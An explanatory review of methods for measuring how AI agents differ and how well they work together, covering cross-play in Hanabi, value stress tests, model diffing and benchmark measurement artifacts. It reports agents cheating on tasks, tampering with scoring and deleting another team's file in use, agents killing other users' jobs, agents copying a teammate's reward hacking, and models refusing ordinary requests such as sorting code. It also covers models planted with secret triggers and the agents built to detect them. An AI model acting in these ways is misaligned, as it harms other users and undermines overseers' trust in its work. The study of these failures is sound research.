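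Reward distances can match the conflict in the two-machine problem if we define each agent's reward by who gets which machine. When both users need the GPU, A's rewards for the two allocations are 10 and 2, while B's are 2 and 10, so the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1, its maximum. When the users need different machines, both agents' rewards are 10 and 2, so the distance is 0.

But this requires an explicit reward for each agent over everything that both of them might do. Language models don't come with one, so someone would have to infer it from their choices. The guarantees also assume a single optimiser in an environment that responds to its actions in a fixed way, which isn't true when its partner adapts. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

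### Conflict within a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population have conflicting goals. If every goal conflicts completely with every other, this is

misalignment = Σ 2 × n_g × n_h / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of agents, n_g and n_h are the numbers that hold goals g and h, and the sum runs over all pairs of different goals. If six of ten agents have one goal and four have another, the score is 2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9), or 0.53. In a very large population with the same split, it is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4², or 0.48. The large population's score is lower because an agent can't be paired with itself, which matters more in a small group. With two goals, the highest score for a large population is 0.5, so a split of six to four is almost as divided as possible.

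The full version allows partial conflict, gives more weight to issues that matter to both agents, and produces separate scores for different areas. In a case study of a customer, a shop and its recommendation system, the score was 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. The recommendation system suited the customer when she ordered her usual food, but not when its late-night suggestions led her to buy holiday decorations she didn't need. A single distance would hide this difference. However, the researchers chose the amount of conflict and the weights themselves.

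For only two agents, the basic formula gives 1 if their goals conflict and 0 if they don't, so it returns what the researchers already assumed. Two agents with the same goal always get 0, which is wrong when both want the same GPU. We could rename their goals "A gets the GPU" and "B gets the GPU" and enter a conflict of 1, but we'd first have to know that they were rivals. Kierans and colleagues had to add conflict by hand in a case study where a self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision but may disagree about who should move.

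The score also doesn't count benefits that agents can bring each other, so two agents that would gain from swapping machines score zero, the same as two that have nothing to do with each other. It ignores differences in power and describes the agents' goals at only one moment. Kierans and colleagues tested it in simulations of up to 1,000 agents, where it rose with the number of conflicting goals and with the amount of conflict between them. Both increases mostly follow from the formula, and the simulations don't test whether populations with higher scores have more actual conflicts.

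### LLM Chemistry

Sanchez and Hitaj (2025), in *LLM Chemistry Estimation for Multi-LLM Recommendation*, tried to measure how well language models complement each other when they answer the same question and grade each other's answers. Their method gives each group of models a penalty, to which each answer adds (1 − quality) × (1 − accuracy), divided by the answer's rank in the group. Quality is the grade the models agree on for that answer, and accuracy reflects how reliable the model that wrote it is at answering and grading.

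The benefit of adding model a to a group is how much it lowers the cost. The chemistry of a and b measures how much this benefit changes when b is also in the group:

chem(a, b) = max |benefit of a without b − benefit of a with b| / cost with both

The maximum is over all groups of other models that a and b could join. In the paper's example, adding a to a group containing only c lowers the cost by 0.08, but by only 0.01 if b is already there. The cost with all three is 0.05, so the chemistry is (0.08 − 0.01)/0.05, or 1.4.

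Here, the score is high even though a is almost redundant once b is present. If a had been worth 0.01 without b and 0.08 with it, the score would have been the same, because the vertical bars remove the sign. The score therefore shows that two models affect each other's usefulness, but not whether they help or hinder each other. The cost also depends on each answer's own grades, so two equally bad answers count the same whether they contain the same mistake or different ones. That difference matters when one model is supposed to catch another's errors.

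Choosing groups by chemistry had mixed results. Groups of five models chosen this way judged whether political statements were true with an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the best simpler method. Groups of three summarising medical conversations scored 0.70, while the best simpler method got a perfect score. On repairing programs, every score was perfect.

Sanchez and Hitaj also tested whether chemistry predicted complementarity, which they measured with an index of how varied and how strong a group's members were. The strongest significant correlation for each task was 0.32 for judging statements, −0.23 for medical summaries and −0.15 for program repair. Even the largest corresponds to only about 10% of the variation. Because the sign changes between tasks, someone using the score on a new task wouldn't know whether to look for a high or low value.

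### Measuring compatibility by letting agents play

Two agents can have the same reward function and still do badly together. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, without communicating, and both receive the reward in the table for that pair of actions.

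| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You pick 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **You pick 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **You pick 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the distance between two agents' goals nor the distance between their actions is enough to work out how well they will do together. A team that practises together can earn 2 by always picking action 1 or always picking action 2, and the game favours neither. If a player from a team that settled on 1 meets a player from a team that settled on 2, both get −2, even though they have the same goal. Their actions are completely different, but so are those of a player who always picks 1 and a partner who always picks 3, and that pair earns 1.

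Cross-play avoids this problem by having the agents play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two agents as

XP(A, B) = ½ × [score with A first and B second + score with B first and A second]

Scoring every pair in a set of agents this way gives a square table, with each agent's score with itself on the diagonal. The difference between the average on the diagonal and the average elsewhere measures how much the agents rely on familiar partners.

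Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited number of hints, which they use to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Agents that train together often give hints a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which a hint about blue cards can mean "play your leftmost card". This works well when both players have learned the same code, but can be disastrous otherwise.

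Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured the effect in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

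Other-Play addresses this by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training. The colours are interchangeable under the rules, but a card that looks blue to one player may now look red to the other, so codes that depend on a particular colour stop working. In the three-action game, Other-Play randomly swaps actions 1 and 2 for the partner. Picking 1 then earns 2 half the time and −2 half the time, so it's better to pick 3 and always earn 1.

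The table gives average Hanabi scores from this experiment and a later one by Forkel and colleagues.

| Experiment and training method | Players | With themselves | With each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: SAD | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hu and colleagues: SAD with Other-Play | 2 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hu and colleagues: SAD with Other-Play and an extra prediction task | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
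| Forkel and colleagues: little randomness in training | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues: more randomness in training | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues: little randomness in training | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Forkel and colleagues: more randomness in training | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The agents whose scores fell from 23.97 to 2.52 had four different network designs as well as different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. People often attribute the fall to the seeds alone. Hu and colleagues also report results for some earlier agents that differed only in seed, which scored 23.99 with themselves and 20.99 with each other. But in Forkel and colleagues' experiment, agents within each row of the table also differed only in seed, so separate training runs alone can cause severe failures, particularly with four players.

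Forkel and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by rewarding agents more strongly for random choices during training, then having them always take their most likely action after training. In two-player games, this barely changed agents' scores with copies of themselves, so one could not have told from those scores alone which agents could work with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a conventionally trained agent. Both agents scored about 24 points with copies of themselves, but people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the conventional one. The agent that did better in cross-play with other AI agents also did better with people, but two agents are too few to show how reliably cross-play predicts this.

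### The limits of cross-play

How well a cross-play score applies to new partners depends on how much they differ from the partners tested. Wolski and colleagues varied programming details such as the number of layers and the learning schedule, as separate developers using the same method might. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. The small difference is reassuring, but all the agents were trained with Other-Play. *Any-Play* found that agents trained with Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning did worse when paired with agents trained by different methods. Models from competing companies are probably more like these mixed pairs, but the results may not apply to language models at all, because language models learn many shared conventions from human text.

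Agents that score higher with strangers can also score lower with familiar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 with separately trained Other-Play agents. Agents at the first level of Off-Belief Learning, which use no conventions, scored 20.52 with copies and 20.41 with separately trained agents. The better method therefore depends on whether an agent will play with copies of itself or with strangers trained by the same method, and a single compatibility score for each method would not show this.

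Hanabi has the advantage that both players get the same score. In the budget problem, a pair that splits the money equally could produce the same total value as a pair in which one agent takes everything. The ranking of pairs could therefore depend on what researchers count as failure.

Cross-play also requires many games. With n models, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different models, so doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the work. For 100 models, that makes 4,950 pairs, and playing each pair ten times in each order takes 99,000 games for a single task. There are 161,700 possible groups of three. A score based on separate measurements of each model would need only 100 sets of measurements, so it would be very useful even if it predicted cross-play results imperfectly.

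The results also apply only to the tasks the agents played. Extra randomness made agents compatible in Hanabi, but closing the gap in Yokai took so much of it that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Similarly, two assistants might share a budget without trouble for a hundred nights because all the jobs fit, then fail on the first night when they don't. Testing them on more nights when all the jobs fit wouldn't reveal this failure.

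## What do tests designed to make models disagree reveal?

If two assistants fail only on the rare nights when the jobs don't fit the budget, we can wait for such a night or construct one. Software engineers construct such cases with differential testing, in which they run two systems on the same inputs and look for disagreements.

### Differential testing

William McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). He wanted to find bugs in compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Testers usually need to know the correct output to tell whether a program is wrong. McKeeman instead generated random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler probably had a bug, and he could investigate without first working out the correct output.

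This method misses any bug that all the compilers share. It can also raise false alarms, because the definition of C leaves some results open. For example, the definition doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct compilers can produce programs that print different numbers. Their disagreement reveals a gap in the definition of the language.

Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their software starts with an input that several networks classify the same way, such as a photo of a road. It changes the input step by step to make one network disagree with the rest, while trying to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. It makes only realistic changes, such as different lighting. In one case, a network for self-driving cars correctly turned left on the original image but turned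 right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

DeepXplore calculates how small changes to the input affect each network's output, which requires access to the networks' internals. Companies rarely give outsiders this access to their best language models, so recent tests use other language models to write the inputs. Disagreement between language models is also harder to interpret, because many requests have no single right answer and a model can give different answers to the same request.

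### Requests that force a choice

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that make models choose between two good things. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' catalogue. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that an assistant would struggle to answer without partly sacrificing one value. It then wrote two more versions, each from a user who already favoured one of the values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

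Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the requests. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. Their main counts cover a subset of about 300,000 that differed enough from each other to produce different behaviour in the models.

Twelve models, all now old, then answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Zhang and colleagues got inconsistent scores when they asked a model to score the answers directly, so they used two steps. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). A model then matched each of the twelve answers to the closest description.

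The disagreement on request x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max over the two values of SD(scores of the models in M)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average. The researchers calculated it for each of the two values, and D is the larger result. They counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to score 3 or more points apart. For example, if six models score 6 and the other six score 3, D is exactly 1.5.

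D measures how divided the whole group is, so it can miss a large disagreement between two particular models. If eleven models score 0 and one scores 5, D is only about 1.4. A single dissenting model puts a request in the high-disagreement set only if it scores at the opposite end of the scale from all the others. Someone choosing two assistants would do better to calculate D for just those two.

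At least one pair of models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000. In one scenario, an internet company serves rich cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge poorer communities less. Zhang and colleagues report in a summary of the work that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for prices based on equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

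Models from the same developer also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models, 26,295 with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models, and 20,790 among the five Anthropic models. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, which belong to the same generation, disagreed strongly in 9,245 scenarios.

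Some of this could be random variation, because the formula uses only one answer per model. Scoring two answers from the same model would show how much of D comes from random variation, as Gonuguntla's same-model runs did for sequences of actions.

### What distinguished the developers

To find out what the models preferred, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus list the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, then sorted these into 26 categories. In the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models most often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok towards emotional depth. Other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, did not differ clearly by developer, although some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

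Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, defined as answers at least 4 points away from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most, for opposite reasons. Grok 4 answered requests that most other models refused, such as one for a no-limits stand-up routine about suicide, and told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude models were sometimes much stricter than the rest. Three of them wouldn't write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father, and three wouldn't simply hand over code for sorting a list, because it was for an assignment.

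These examples show concretely how the models differ, which an embedding distance can't do. But the list of values came from Claude's conversations, and most of the judges were Claude models, so the test may be more sensitive to the values that Claude expresses. Jung and colleagues' questionnaire results are also a reason to check whether such preferences persist when the question changes.

### Disagreement and flaws in OpenAI's rules

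OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. All five OpenAI models in the test were supposed to follow it, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that requests on which the models disagreed would expose problems in the document. Disagreements between compilers can be used in the same way to find gaps in the definition of C.

They had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole document and judge whether each answer complied. They flagged an answer if most of the judges considered it a breach or couldn't tell. The table shows the results for 1,000 random scenarios from each group.

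| Scenarios | All five answers pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scenario | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise from 23.9% to 82.1% is partly expected from the design, because the more widely five answers vary, the more likely it is that at least one falls outside any fixed boundary. The last column is better evidence that the rules are unclear or inconsistent. If they were clear and consistent, a wider range of answers should make it more likely that at least one complied, yet all five failed more often. In a further comparison, all five answers were flagged in 0.7% of scenarios where disagreement was low and 9.7% where it was high.

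Some of these cases do seem to be contradictions. One principle in the document is to assume that users have good intentions, but others restrict dangerous information. If a user asks for something risky that also has a legitimate research use, answering may break the restrictions, while refusing may break the principle of assuming good intentions. In other cases, the wording is vague. The opposing answers about pricing for poorer regions both counted as breaches of the principle of keeping an objective point of view, but it is unclear what an objective answer would be.

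The judges disagreed too, with any two giving the same verdict 68 to 77% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user demanded a bank's secret formula for approving loans, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this, but o3 counted it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as further evidence that the document is ambiguous. That is plausible, but the splits also mean that the percentages in the table depend on the choice of judges. When a flag from any one judge was enough, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%.

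Disagreement is therefore a useful but imprecise way to find scenarios worth reading. Even where disagreement was high, more than 90% of scenarios had at least one answer that passed by majority vote. More extreme requests might also cause both more disagreement and stricter judgements, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the rules had no flaw.

Like the compiler tests, this method misses problems that every model shares. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals broke principles about presenting any point of view, but comparing the models could not reveal this because they all refused.

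These results don't show that models that disagree will fail when they interact. Disagreement predicted a flaw in a document, and the models in the experiment never interacted with each other. To test for interaction failures, researchers would have to put pairs of models together in high- and low-disagreement scenarios and compare how often they fail.

### Having a model describe the differences

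Zhang and colleagues decided in advance to look for differences in values. Model diffing is more open-ended, because software compares two models and proposes descriptions of how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies, so both methods also work on commercial models.

Both methods start by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. The software then uses embeddings to group similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables than Model B".

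The other method passes all the replies through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature might be active when the text contains a table. The software picks the features that are active much more often for one model's replies and turns them into claims.

Kempf and colleagues then tested the claims on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, a language model judged whether the behaviour was present and, if so, which model showed it more. This gives two numbers:

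frequency = (pairs where the behaviour appears) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where the predicted model shows it more) / (pairs where the behaviour appears)

A single score that combines how often a claim applies with how often it is right can be misleading. If the score is the percentage of pairs the claim gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, a claim that applies to 4% of pairs and is always right scores 4 points. A claim that applies to every pair and is right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, also scores 4.

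Language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each claim was, on scales from 1 to 5. These ratings are subjective, but they can penalise claims that are accurate but useless.

The two methods did about equally well in accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler one produced more abstract claims, and more of its claims usually held up on the data they came from. For example, when Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method produced the claim that the newer version organised information in tables, while the autoencoder method produced the claim that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

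In the two other comparisons, the models had a known difference from the original. One was a small Qwen model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, and both methods detected its harmful advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). Only the simpler method detected that the retrained model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original's 496.

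The other was a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Neither method discovered this. Both showed instead that its answers were shorter and worse, which was a side effect of the training. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model reason to reveal its assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Kempf and colleagues also used KL divergence to locate the words on which two models' probabilities differed most, but this mainly identified formatting habits.

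### Agents that choose their own questions

Researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", software that chooses the prompts itself. Over up to ten rounds, an agent can send messages to two models, request up to five replies at a time from each, and use what it learns to decide what to ask next. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state what the difference is and when it occurs.

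The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of Gemini models, starting from different prompts, and had another model select the most interesting findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did this only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name. Spot checks confirmed the findings they covered.

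An agent that has to find a difference might invent one, so Google DeepMind also had it compare a model with itself. The agent rarely reported a difference. The researchers then gave one of two otherwise identical models a secret rule, such as replying in French to any prompt of under 30 words. The agent earned half a point for correctly identifying the behaviour and half a point for the trigger, with a quarter point for a narrower version of either. In the French case, it got full marks for reporting that the model switched to English once prompts passed about 180 characters.

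The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than what triggered it. Its results also depended on the starting prompts. In one run, the trigger was misspelled prompts, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained spelling mistakes, and the agent missed the rule completely.

Comparing two models helped agents find subtle changes. In one test, a model had been altered to change how far it indented Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent, which compared two models, noticed that the indentation differed but not that mentions of animals triggered the difference. An agent that could see only the altered model reported instead that it named nearly all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may be true but wasn't the change being tested. The diffing agent nearly always scored higher on tests of this kind.

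It still missed the Gemma model's assumption about women, so choosing the prompts doesn't guarantee finding the important difference. Most of these comparisons were also between closely related models. Models from different companies probably differ in many more ways, which would make the important differences harder to pick out from the rest.

What triggers a behaviour may matter as much for interactions as the behaviour itself. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, GPT agents killed other users' jobs. A diffing agent that could vary the budget, the deadlines and the partner's messages might discover when they do this, which would be more useful for a forecast than knowing only that they can. So far, however, diffing agents have questioned models one at a time, with no partner present.

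### Where models differ and how often

A search for disagreements can find rare ones that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose two assistants handle one situation in 1,000 differently. A random sample of 100 situations has about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000. A good search might find ten examples in an afternoon. But it could find ten similar examples if the assistants disagreed in one situation in ten, so we can learn from them where the models can differ but almost nothing about how often they do.

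Models wrote the 70,000 scenarios specifically to be difficult, so the wide divergence that Zhang and colleagues found in nearly a quarter of them also doesn't show how often models diverge in ordinary conversations. The 13.9% of replies with tables is much closer to a rate for ordinary use, because those prompts came from real users.

Giving every model the same scenarios makes it possible to compare how often each one does something. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries to reach a goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in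 a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

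The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise, and Google's models alone span most of it. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the range of rates reasonably consistent with its results, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Two models' cheating rates only partly determine how often they differ. Suppose we match each run by one model with a run by the other on the same scenario. If the rates are 0.8% and 62.8%, exactly one of the two models must have cheated in at least 62% of the matched runs. If both rates are 4.1%, the difference between them is zero, but that share could be anywhere from 0%, if the models cheated in exactly the same matched runs, to 8.2%, if they never cheated on the same scenario.

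The rates are also specific to these 25 scenarios. On another benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives both the same score. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In one environment designed to tempt agents, adding a line to the prompt about the task being part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as tentative, but they suggest that the difference between two models' rates can depend on one sentence in the prompt.

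A partner can change the rates even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in experiments with six leading models, that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it.

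## Do measured differences in values hold up when the question changes?

If one sentence in a prompt can change how often a model cheats, a gap between two models on a single prompt is weak evidence that their values differ. The gap needs to be clearly larger than the noise floor, which is how much one model's answers vary when researchers repeat, reword or translate the question.

The table shows how often each assistant in two invented pairs gives up budget for another user's urgent job, under three wordings of the same request.

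| | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Wording 2 | 54% | 56% | 54% | 44% |
| Wording 3 | 48% | 62% | 48% | 38% |

With the first wording, A is 10 points above B in both pairs, and every assistant varies by 12 points across the wordings. In the first pair, the 10-point gap is misleading, because B is 14 points ahead with the third wording and 2 points ahead on average. In the second pair, the wording shifts both assistants equally, so the gap is always 10 points. Someone who used only the first wording couldn't tell these cases apart, and repeating it would only measure the same 10-point gap more precisely.

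The uncertainty therefore depends on how much the gap itself varies across wordings. In the first pair, the gaps are 10, −2 and −14 points, with a standard deviation of 12. Dividing this by the square root of three, the number of wordings, gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the average gap of −2 is indistinguishable from zero.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two acceptable choices. One scale measured how often a model made the more secular choice, and the other how often it favoured personal freedom over obedience. The average across both scales and all models was 80% when the model judged someone else's behaviour but only 57% when it acted as a user's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second on both scales in all four roles, but T-lite, a Russian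 model, moved from 19th to 4th on the freedom scale. A test that asks models to judge other people could therefore be a poor guide to how they act for a user.

For 11 of the models, Didenko and colleagues also changed the language and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Rankings barely changed with temperature (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two scales) and changed somewhat more when the scenarios were in Russian (0.90 and 0.79). They didn't test rewording. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), earlier studies found that paraphrasing a political statement can reverse a model's answer, although larger models are more robust.

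The order of the options could also have affected the scores. The secular or pro-freedom choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order never changed. A model that tended to pick the second option would have scored as secular and pro-freedom.

### Always picking the same letter

The usual remedy is to swap the options in half of the runs. But Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that swapping can make a model that always picks the same letter look perfectly balanced.

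Suppose a test asks 40 times whether an agent should give up its budget for a stranger's urgent job. In the first 20 runs, A means "give it up" and B means "keep it". In the other 20, the meanings are swapped. A model that always answers B will give up the budget in exactly half of the runs. A model that weighs the two options and finds them equally good would do so in about half. Swapping the meanings keeps a habit of answering B from looking like a preference for one option, but makes it look like neutrality instead.

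Won and colleagues call this position lock. In one of their dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, which gave it a score of exactly 0.50.

They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, 40 times each. For every model they calculated a common index of how strongly it commits to its choices:

commitment = average of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular option in a dilemma. The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice and 0 if it splits every dilemma evenly. A dilemma counted as locked if the model most often chose the same letter in both option orders.

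The correlation between the share of locked dilemmas and the commitment index was −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that this mostly follows from the index's formula. A locked dilemma adds roughly zero to the index, so a model that is locked on 60% of dilemmas can't score much above 0.4.

Better evidence comes from repeating the test with different software and settings. The table shows two of the models that had looked uncommitted.

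| Model | How the researchers ran it | Locked dilemmas | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct programming interface (API) | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API with reasoning available | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Client with a small reasoning budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | API with reasoning available | 22% | 0.63 |

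An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so the final figure of 22% for each model is not evidence of a lock. Reasoning can't explain most of the change in Opus's commitment score, because the score rose when the researchers switched from the client to the API with reasoning still off.

The choice of software can create a difference as large as the difference between two models. When Won and colleagues switched Opus from the subscription client to the API, its P values moved by 0.31 on average and crossed 0.5 in four of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's P values moved by only 0.008 between two ways of running it, but by about 0.25 with a third.

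Position lock is unlikely to explain cases where two models clearly lean towards opposite options, because a locked model stays near 0.5. Such cases made up 73 to 88% of the distance between Grok-3 and each of five other models, though these percentages are uncertain because they come from only 18 dilemmas.

### Agreeing with everything

Questionnaires have a related problem, because some models give high or low ratings whatever the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that measures each trait with statements pointing in opposite directions. For neuroticism, these include "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If F and R are a model's average ratings for the two kinds of statement on a scale from 1 to 5, then

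trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire containing only statements where agreement indicates neuroticism would give it a 4 for neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues found that bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The ten commercial models had less bias than the downloadable ones, but still had some.

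Models still differ after researchers remove these habits. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten downloadable models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, giving about 75 million ratings in total. With these ratings, they could separate four sources of variation: what all the models agreed on, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, random changes between repeats, and a model's distinctive responses to particular words.

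The last source accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings. This is good evidence of stable differences between models, but Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist in realistic contexts or affect what the models do.

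### Repeated runs and other languages

Agents that use tools can vary even more, because an early action determines what information they have later. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models, all now old, ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Over the ten runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Llama's runs had diverged by the second action in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

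The same distance between two runs could therefore be unusual for Claude and ordinary for Llama, so each model needs its own noise floor. Mehta also ranked the four models using only one run per question, and the ranking was wrong 29.3% of the time.

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built a noise floor into their measure of how much an agent's actions change with the language of a task. They ran each task twice in every language and calculated

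retention = (agreement between runs in two languages) / (agreement between two runs in the same language)

For example, if agreement is 0.90 between two English runs and 0.65 between an English run and a Hindi run, retention is 0.65/0.90, or 72%. With random sampling turned off, the four main models each kept 71 to 73% of their behaviour when the language changed. The choice of model explained only 5.7% of the variation in retention, while the choice of benchmark explained 26.9%.

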